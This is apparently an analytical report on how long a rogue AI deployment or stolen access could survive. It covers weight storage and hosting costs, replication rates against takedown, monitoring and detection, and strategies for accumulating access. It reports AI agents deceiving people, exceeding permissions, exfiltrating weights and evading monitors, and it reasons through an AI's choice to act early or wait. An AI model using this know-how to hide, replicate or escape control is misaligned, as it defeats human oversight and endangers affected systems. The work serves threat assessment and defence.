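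METR assessed the agents' means (which harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, specifies that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

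The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary. A rogue deployment needs software skills to get started, but it also needs those weaker skills to last. AISI similarly found that models were weakest at the stage of keeping access.

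*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR for the view that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks that take people weeks. At the time, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take people about two hours. By June 2026, METR was reporting success at some weeks-long software tasks. Task length alone therefore no longer explains why an agent could not sustain a rogue deployment, but an agent's weakness at hiding might.

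On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Air and colleagues cite one such scenario, in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

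On opportunity, METR thought monitoring would probably work because the most advanced models still had to reason in written language to solve hard problems.

METR gave no durations. Its conclusion covers what would happen if a company investigated, and a deployment that could not survive an investigation may still last until one begins. The Hugging Face incident is an example, although OpenAI had knowingly started those agents. On-call staff noticed the agents' unauthorised communication on 27 June but let the evaluation continue, and the agents kept administrator access until 5 July. On 19 July, responders began to stop another evaluation and deleted the agents' newer administrator accounts within hours.

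The companies also had some influence over what METR published. They could redact details, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions. However, it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

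Its finding also depends on the company controlling the hardware. A company that discovers a rogue deployment in its own data centre can cut the power, but a copy elsewhere may be in a country whose authorities will not help shut it down.

### Storing weights and running them

Unlike a stolen key, a file of weights lasts until the storage fails or somebody deletes it. Its size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or 525 gigabytes at half a byte, though the smaller format usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. An ordinary external hard drive can hold either version.

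These sizes are realistic. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. The 122-billion-parameter model in the test by Air and colleagues took up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter.

Stored copies also benefit fully from redundancy, because they are identical and any one of them is enough. Suppose an AI has five copies in unrelated places, each with a 20 per cent chance of being lost in any year. The chance that all five are gone is 0.03 per cent after one year and about 14 per cent after five. One investigation could still find several of them, for example by following transfer records.

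A developer that found and deleted one hidden copy of a model would still have difficulty establishing that there were no others. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that ordinary training already spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves numerous checkpoints. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. He is mainly concerned with governments that need to convince each other that they have deleted weights, but a developer searching for a hidden copy has a similar problem. OpenAI took until 29 July to shut down one of its own checkpoints.

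However, a stored file does nothing until a person or program runs it. When an AI relies on a program on a compromised machine to start the copy later, the plan can last no longer than the AI's foothold on that machine. If the file has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the year and the foothold has a half-life of 122 days, the chance that both are available after a year is 0.95 × 0.126, or 12 per cent. A human accomplice might be more dependable, but could also lose interest or go to the police.

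A running copy needs far more than a hard drive, because its weights normally have to fit in its GPUs' memory. Air and colleagues used GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. They give rental prices of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, a type used in data centres, and $1 to $2 an hour for one A100, an older type. The table uses the H100 price for the larger model.

| Model | Size of weights | GPUs | Rent for a year of continuous use |
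|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Under 119 GB | 1 A100 | $9,000 to $18,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2 H100s | $44,000 to $70,000 |
| 1.05 trillion parameters at half a byte | 525 GB | At least 7 H100s | $153,000 to $245,000 |
| 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte | 1.05 TB | At least 14 H100s | $307,000 to $491,000 |

The last two rows are minimums because a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. But one set of GPUs can handle many conversations at once, so the rent would pay for more than one agent. The amounts are small compared with the cost of training. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

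A copy on rented hardware has to pay regular bills, and a failed payment or an identity check can end its access even if no one suspects an AI. A copy on hijacked hardware pays no rent, but the owner may notice that the GPUs are busy. Air and colleagues list other signs, including large file transfers and network scanning, although companies that work with AI produce similar traffic every day.

A human intruder can leave a stolen password unused for months, roughly as Volt Typhoon did, but a running copy of a model keeps its hardware busy. The copy could run for only an hour a week to attract less attention, but it would then have little time to plan, earn money or replace lost access. A copy would therefore last longer in storage, but an AI that wanted it to accomplish something would have to run it and accept a higher loss rate.

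### Falling behind newer models

Stored weights also lose value because other models improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the highest score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continues, a copy of today's best model will fall about 14 points further behind the newest best model each year.

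AISI's 2025 report put openly available models four to eight months behind the best closed models, a gap of about 5 to 9 points at Epoch's rate. If a model were stolen on the day of its release, a model that is free to download would thus match it within that time. After that, a human buyer would have little reason to pay for the stolen copy or take risks to protect it.

AISI's shorter estimate comes from an index of common benchmarks, and the longer one comes from METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. AISI says the two estimates may differ because open models have more difficulty with long tasks. Staying hidden for months is a long task, so the eight-month figure may be the better guide here. However, AISI regards that figure as an upper bound and is uncertain how the gap will change.

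A hidden copy's own abilities do not decline over time. The same weights on the same hardware will write programs as well in 2028 as in 2026. If the copy can break into a particular unpatched server today, it can still do so in two years, provided nobody has changed the server. The copy will do worse only at tasks where the result depends on someone else's ability, such as evading a security team that uses newer models.

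In tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 per cent. A hidden copy of Opus 4 would still succeed 6 per cent of the time against those servers. But if defenders used a model like Opus 4.6 to find and repair the same flaws, the older copy might find nothing left to exploit. The index can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because a lead of 14 points does not translate into a chance of detection.

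A hidden copy would also have to compete for income. A copy with 1.05 trillion parameters would need to earn roughly $18 to $28 an hour just to rent seven GPUs continuously. Once an equally good open model exists, legitimate companies can offer the same work without hiding, probably at a lower price. Fraud might remain profitable for longer, but it gives police and payment companies a reason to look for the copy.

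An outdated copy could replace itself with a newer, stronger open model by downloading one. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them, which the researchers had not suggested. But the new model might not share the old one's aims. If, as Bostrom argued, an AI wants something with its own goals to carry on, replacing its weights could prevent that. It might try to train the new model to share those goals, which would take more hardware and could fail.

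### Whether authorities could shut down escaped copies

According to Air and colleagues, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Barnett cites it when describing how such agents might last by obtaining computing power, copying their weights to new servers and adapting to attempts to stop them. He thinks a dangerous system with these abilities could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down, but adds that some systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm.

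*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once agents have spread across systems with many owners, no single authority can enforce a shutdown everywhere. A company can switch off its own servers, and a court can order others in its jurisdiction to do the same, but a hidden copy could keep running on any server that neither can reach.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that a network is not uncontrollable just because it is distributed. Operators can preserve their ability to intervene by isolating systems from each other, monitoring them and planning coordinated shutdowns, provided that these measures account for any activity that could continue after some components stop. This is a fair answer for networks whose operators cooperate and have prepared, but it is less convincing for hijacked machines whose owners do not know that a copy is there.

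How long a hidden copy could last depends heavily on the hardware it runs on. In an earlier paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett and two colleagues describe an optimistic case, in which copies run in a few data centres that authorities can easily locate, and a pessimistic one, in which many copies run on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines. They say tracking down the copies could be effectively impossible in the pessimistic case.

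But a copy that moves to personal computers has to be small. Air and colleagues cite an Epoch AI threshold of 40 billion parameters for models that fit on a consumer GPU, and a model with 1.05 trillion parameters is 26 times that size. Splitting it between many home computers would make it slow, because they would have to exchange data constantly over the internet. The most capable copies therefore need data-centre hardware, which is the easiest for authorities to find. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres still hold the great majority of AI computing power, although smuggled chips may leave no formal record. The need for data centres offers less protection as small models improve, and the 27-billion-parameter model that spread across three continents is below the threshold.

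Air and colleagues argue that every copy of a spreading agent must be disabled. They note that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while Mandiant's 2024 report found that organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The agents in the test did not have to search for their targets, which makes the comparison less alarming.

In a simple model, each running copy starts new ones at a rate b and fails at a rate λ, independently of the others. The population tends to grow if b is greater than λ and eventually dies out if b is smaller. Defenders can therefore eliminate the copies by removing them faster than new ones appear, even if they never find them all at once.

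If each copy has a half-life of 14 days, the loss rate λ is about 0.05 a day. If each copy starts a new one every ten days on average, the copying rate b is 0.1 a day. A population that starts with one copy has a probability of λ/b, or about one half, of dying out, and otherwise doubles roughly every two weeks. If it starts with ten copies, the chance that it dies out is below 0.1 per cent. But if defenders reduce the half-life to five days, λ rises to about 0.14 a day and the population halves about every 18 days.

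In the chain that crossed three continents, a new copy appeared every 54 minutes. To stop growth at that pace, defenders would have to remove each copy within 54 minutes on average, and no published detection time is close to that short. If finding a new server takes ten days, ordinary security work might be enough. Nobody has measured how long a model would take to find servers with suitable GPUs that it can break into, so both sides of the dispute can accept the test results and still disagree.

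The model also leaves out two things that help defenders. Easy targets would run out as the population grew, which would lower b. Many copies could also be lost at once, for instance if a cloud company recognised one and searched its systems for the rest. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* recommends identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, which would make it harder for copies to replace what they lose.

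*The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests, however, that the population of copies could become harder to remove over time, because those better at avoiding detection or making money would outlast the others. Similarly, in the earlier mixture of fragile and durable footholds, those that survive the first months are mostly durable. The effect could be stronger with AI copies because the survivors can multiply.

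Governments could in principle take much more drastic action. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would act against the rogue system. Vox wrote that destroying a rogue AI might require taking down the internet or large parts of it. Barnett doubts that even an electromagnetic pulse would be enough, because some data centres are shielded against it.

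Such measures would do so much damage that a government would consider them only in an emergency. Vermeer's paper assumes an imminent and catastrophic threat. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A copy that was only waiting would not set off such a response. It would face fraud checks, unpaid bills and curious system administrators, and the evidence on ordinary intruders suggests that these remove some footholds within days and miss others for years.

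Authorities might also stop every running copy but miss weights stored on a disk somewhere. Those weights would not be dangerous until somebody ran them, and by then the model might be well behind the ones defenders use. But anyone who found a single copy and had suitable hardware could start the model again.

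## Whether data on human intruders predicts an AI's access

Nearly all measured dwell times come from intrusions by people. In November 2026 Google reported the first case its researchers had seen in which attackers used an AI that found flaws and broke in without human direction. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the system ran round the clock and attacked websites whose owners had not yet installed published security fixes.

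Human records may still be useful because an AI could do much the same things with its access. Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because both can misuse access that their organisation gave them. But their argument is about the harm each could do, and two intruders who can do the same harm may keep their access for very different lengths of time.

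A better reason is that routine maintenance, such as retiring a server, ends access whoever the intruder is. The loss rate λ is therefore the sum of a routine part, which should be the same for humans and AIs, and a detection part, which may differ. Suppose each accounts for half of the losses behind a 122-day half-life. An AI that nobody could detect would still have a half-life of 244 days, from maintenance alone. An AI that defenders detected at twice the usual rate would have a half-life of 81 days. The even split is invented, but maintenance limits how long any intruder keeps access, unless the intruder can prevent it.

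### Faster entry and shorter tasks

A program can work through nights and weekends, while a person who works 40 hours a week is active for less than a quarter of the time. This advantage is smaller against state espionage groups, which can employ people in shifts, than against individual criminals. Running many agents probably matters more, since all of them can use what one discovers, as happened in July.

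Fast replacement increases the number of footholds an AI has at any time, but it doesn't make any of them last longer. Each new break-in also gives somebody another chance to notice. Google found the system it described in November because the system's server was open to the internet, so a careless operator can still expose an automated intruder.

An AI may also need less time inside a network, which would make short-lived access more useful. If a human team needs 30 days to reach its goal and its access has a half-life of 14 days, the team has a 23 per cent chance of keeping access long enough. An AI that needs only one day would have a 71 per cent chance, even if better defences had cut the half-life to two days. OpenAI's agents gained deep access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours, although nobody has timed a human team on the same network.

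Criminal groups already use some access within seconds. Many specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group, which may install ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start immediately. In 2025, 30 per cent of ransomware cases began with access that another group had already gained, twice the share in 2024.

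The second group may stay for days, so the 22 seconds are not a dwell time. The figure also comes from criminals who want money quickly. But it is good evidence that access can be useful within a minute if somebody has prepared the next step. An AI that had prepared in the same way could break in when an opportunity came instead of maintaining access for months. Footholds held in reserve would then be less useful to it, and short dwell times would be no reason for defenders to feel safer.

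### AI-assisted detection and patching

Hugging Face says that the AI agents it used to investigate the July intrusion worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when this would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, which it ran on its own machines. A defender without such a model ready could lose time.

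It is less clear how much AI helped with detection. Hugging Face's July disclosure credits its AI-assisted system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. However, noze, citing the later timeline, reports that the system had not raised the alerts to the right severity and that the signals were never connected during the attack.

Faster analysis alone would not shorten the longest intrusions much. If defenders take 122 days to detect an intruder and another 28 to remove it, the intruder has access for 150 days. Removing the intruder ten times faster would cut this to 125 days, while halving the detection time would cut it to 89.

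How well AI-assisted patching works depends on who has to write the fix. In April 2026 Anthropic started a project that gives selected organisations its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. The project's first update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and businesses used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 in three weeks, mostly in their own code. But volunteers maintain much open-source software, and only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had been patched. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

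By November the backlog had grown. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws, about 4 per cent of those that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since September. The maintainer of cURL examined 34 of the reports he received and judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity's count may be too low, since Anthropic had warned in May that some projects fix flaws without announcing it. It also includes minor flaws, which maintainers may reasonably leave for later.

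Companies then have to install the fixes. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and several other organisations, which suggest that hurried patching was breaking systems. Companies might respond by testing patches for longer, which would leave known flaws open.

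The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* is more optimistic, arguing that defenders have at least a temporary advantage, partly because attackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of the flaws found in the first half of the year. But 0.2 per cent of 100,000 flaws is still 200, and an intruder may need only one. Patching also doesn't usually remove an intruder who is already inside.

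The expectation that AI will shorten the life of secret flaws has better support. *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), a newsletter article, describes two serious flaws in the programming language PHP, in code more than a decade old. The security company Calif found them in August with an OpenAI model, and researchers at Wiz found them independently days later with a Google model. If an AI had been saving these flaws, they would have become less useful to it as soon as owners began installing the fix. This one prominent case suggests that different models may find the same flaws at about the same time, but it can't show how often they do.

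### A wider search and similar traces

If defenders suspected that a rogue AI had broken into their network, they would probably search more widely than they do for ordinary spies. As a precaution, Hugging Face began replacing credentials beyond those it knew the agents had affected, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI eventually stopped a whole family of models and began rebuilding an entire cluster. By contrast, US officials left Volt Typhoon in Littleton's network for another month to study the group.

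This comparison is weak evidence, because companies also replace credentials widely after some human intrusions. OpenAI had much more control over its agents than American officials had over Volt Typhoon. Defenders also have to recognise that the intruder is an AI and find out whose it is. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity in June without starting a wide search, and Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it when it disclosed the attack on 16 July.

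Copies of one model might also leave similar traces, so finding one foothold could help investigators find the rest. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists repeated actions, many actions running in parallel and invented details in logs among the signs of an AI-driven attack. *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that Google recognised an AI-written exploit in May partly because its code contained an invented severity score. These signs help to distinguish an AI from a person, but neither source describes a test of whether they could distinguish one model's copies from another's.

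If copies do leave similar traces, an AI would be in greater danger of losing several footholds at once than a group like BRICKSTORM's operators, who used different internet addresses and malware for different victims. But if many different models leave the same traces, investigators might find an AI's footholds without being able to tell that they are connected.

### What a developer can see and stop

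A developer can often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, whereas a security team can't read a human intruder's thoughts. METR reports that one of its researchers took the place of an AI model in a test inside Anthropic and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. However, METR concluded that the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

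Data on human intruders may therefore overestimate how long a model could hide on its developer's own systems, at least while the model has to plan in readable language. Developers don't have this advantage against a hidden copy, because nobody reads its reasoning. The test involved one person at one company, and METR also found that monitoring systems varied in quality.

The developer can also stop the model, which ends any foothold that needs the model to operate it but leaves stolen passwords working.

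### Whether an AI would collect access and wait

These differences affect whether a misaligned AI would want to accumulate access at all. One view, which Ajeya Cotra comes close to holding, is that it would start early because a secret presence can grow. Cotra was one of the outside investigators of the July incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) expected that within about six months, frontier agents would be capable of a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She thinks these agents could weaken the company's monitoring, draw in newer models and try to make them serve the agents' interests. Meanwhile, the company would keep supplying computing power and handing over more of its work.

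Cotra's argument gives strong reason to doubt that stolen access decays at a constant rate. An AI that controlled the monitoring system would become less likely to lose its access as time passed, and could perhaps delay the maintenance that would otherwise remove that access. But the argument depends on several things going right for the AI. If establishing the deployment, weakening the monitoring, recruiting newer models, keeping them loyal and gaining control of the company each had a 70 per cent chance, all five would happen about 17 per cent of the time, which would still be an alarming risk. Cotra notes that the July agents were not trying very hard to be secretive or to plan for the long term.

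A misaligned AI may also have reason to act early. If it waits, it may lose its footholds, further training may change its aims, or its developer may replace it with a newer model. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of success if it acts now and would have a 4 per cent chance in a year, but only a 40 per cent chance of still running with the same aims by then. Waiting gives it a 1.6 per cent chance overall, so it does better by acting now. If AIs act early for this reason, the first attempts would come from relatively weak systems, which people would have a better chance of stopping.

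Exploited zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to eleven in 2026, with 22 in August, according to *Examine Your Assumptions*. The rise is consistent with attackers using secret flaws sooner because they expected to lose them, but also with AI helping them find more.

The case for early action is weaker because an AI has options other than striking now or later. With only a 2 per cent chance of success, it might do better to bargain with people or do its assigned work. It might also mind being replaced less if it expected its successor to have similar aims.

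The third position is that collecting access is a poor plan because the AI might get caught. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates this with a fictional model, CoCo-Q, that secretly wants power. CoCo-Q finds several security flaws in its data centre, but no opportunity promising enough to justify the risk of discovery. It subtly sabotages safety research but never attempts a takeover. A trusted AI also has reason to hold back because its developer may give it more access every year. Stealing credentials could then add little to the access it would get anyway, while putting all of it at risk.

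However, discovery sets an AI back only if somebody acts on it. The agents whose activity OpenAI noticed in June lost nothing for more than a week. Individual agents may also accept risks for the sake of the group. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in July took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to gain information for the others. But when OpenAI responded fully, it stopped the whole family of models, so an AI that cared about other copies of itself would still have reason to be careful.

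A model might also start collecting access before it is good at hiding it. If covert tendencies develop gradually across model generations, developers should catch clumsy attempts before they face an AI that can keep its collected access hidden for years. The July incident fits this expectation, but Cotra worries that it may be the last clear warning, because later groups of agents could cover their tracks better and companies could hide the problem.

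The exposure argument seems the strongest of the three for models as weak at stealth as those METR assessed in early 2026. It would be much weaker if an AI could disable monitoring unnoticed, which is one of the steps Cotra describes. An AI has more reason to act early when it expects to be replaced soon and has a realistic chance of success, but Redwood Research doubts that early models would have such a chance.

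### Access after its holder is stopped

A foothold is useless to an AI that no longer runs, unless somebody else uses it in a way that serves the AI's aims. The most obvious candidate is a hidden copy of the same model, but it would need to know where the foothold is and how to use it. A later model might also use it, but in Redwood Research's story the next model arrives nine months after CoCo-Q. A foothold with a half-life of 122 days would have only about a 21 per cent chance of lasting that long.

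The later model would also have to share the first one's aims. Redwood Research considers three ways a later model might come to help the first AI. The new model might happen to have similar aims, though a developer could make this less likely by changing how it trains each generation. It might reward its predecessor for having helped it, but the two can't agree on this in advance. Or the first AI might secretly influence the new model's training. Redwood Research doubts this would work well, because the developer had failed to control the first AI's aims, and the AI would have to control the new model's aims in secret.

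Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a later model both finds the foothold and uses it for aims the first AI would support. The foothold has a 21 per cent chance of surviving, so the chance that it is ever useful to the first AI is about 5 per cent. An AI that cared only about its own survival would get nothing from it.

Agents can pass on what they know when they have a way to communicate. In July the agent that started the main message board gave a newer agent a dossier of its research. The newer agent, which Wijk and colleagues describe as the older one's designated successor, went on to coordinate hundreds of others. A different model later used a signing key that earlier agents had left behind, though apparently they hadn't left it for others to use. Both cases involved agents on the same company's systems within a few days, so they are weak evidence that an AI could leave access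 that a successor could use months later.

Human criminals could also take over the AI's access, as they already do with footholds that other groups have gained, or they might remove it. Hindustan Times reports that the server Google found held a script for removing backdoors that rival hackers had left on websites. Neither outcome helps the original AI much, but a criminal with one of its passwords could do serious harm, so defenders still need to replace stolen credentials after they have stopped the AI.

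Before it is stopped, an AI might also get some value from its access by telling people about it. Redwood Research proposes that developers offer early misaligned AIs compensation for things such as disclosing security flaws. A flaw that the AI could never safely use would then be worth something to it. This depends on the AI believing that the developer will pay, which Redwood Research considers the main difficulty.

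### Observations that would settle the differences

| Difference from human intruders | Likely effect on an AI's access | Strength of evidence | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without rest and replaces losses quickly | More footholds at any time, but no longer life for each | Moderate: the July incident and one system that Google found | Weekly gains and losses of footholds while defenders are removing them |
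| Needs less time inside | Short access becomes more useful | Moderate: the July incident and the 22-second criminal hand-offs | Times for AI agents and human teams to reach the same goal in the same test network |
| Faces AI-assisted detection | Shorter | Weak: mainly Hugging Face's account | Dwell times for similar intrusions before and after companies adopt it |
| Faces AI-assisted discovery and patching | Secret flaws last for less time; existing footholds change little | Mixed: rapid discovery, but few fixes in open-source software | Yearly rediscovery rates, and how long flaws stay open on working machines |
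| Draws a wider search | Shorter once defenders suspect an AI | Weak: a few responses that differ in other ways | Response records for AI and human intrusions of similar severity |
| Leaves similar traces across copies | More common losses | Weak: known signs separate AI from people | A blind test of whether one copy's traces lead investigators to the others |
| Writes down its reasoning | Shorter on the developer's own systems | Moderate: METR's test with a person in the model's place | The same test with a model, with and without monitoring of its reasoning |
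| Can be stopped by its developer | Shorter for footholds it must operate; stolen credentials remain | Strong on the developer's machines, but not for hidden copies | A drill that times a complete shutdown and checks which credentials still work |
| May have a successor that uses its access | Longer useful life, if their aims agree | Weak: one reused key and one hand-over between agents | Whether a later model uses access left by an earlier one when its task doesn't require it |
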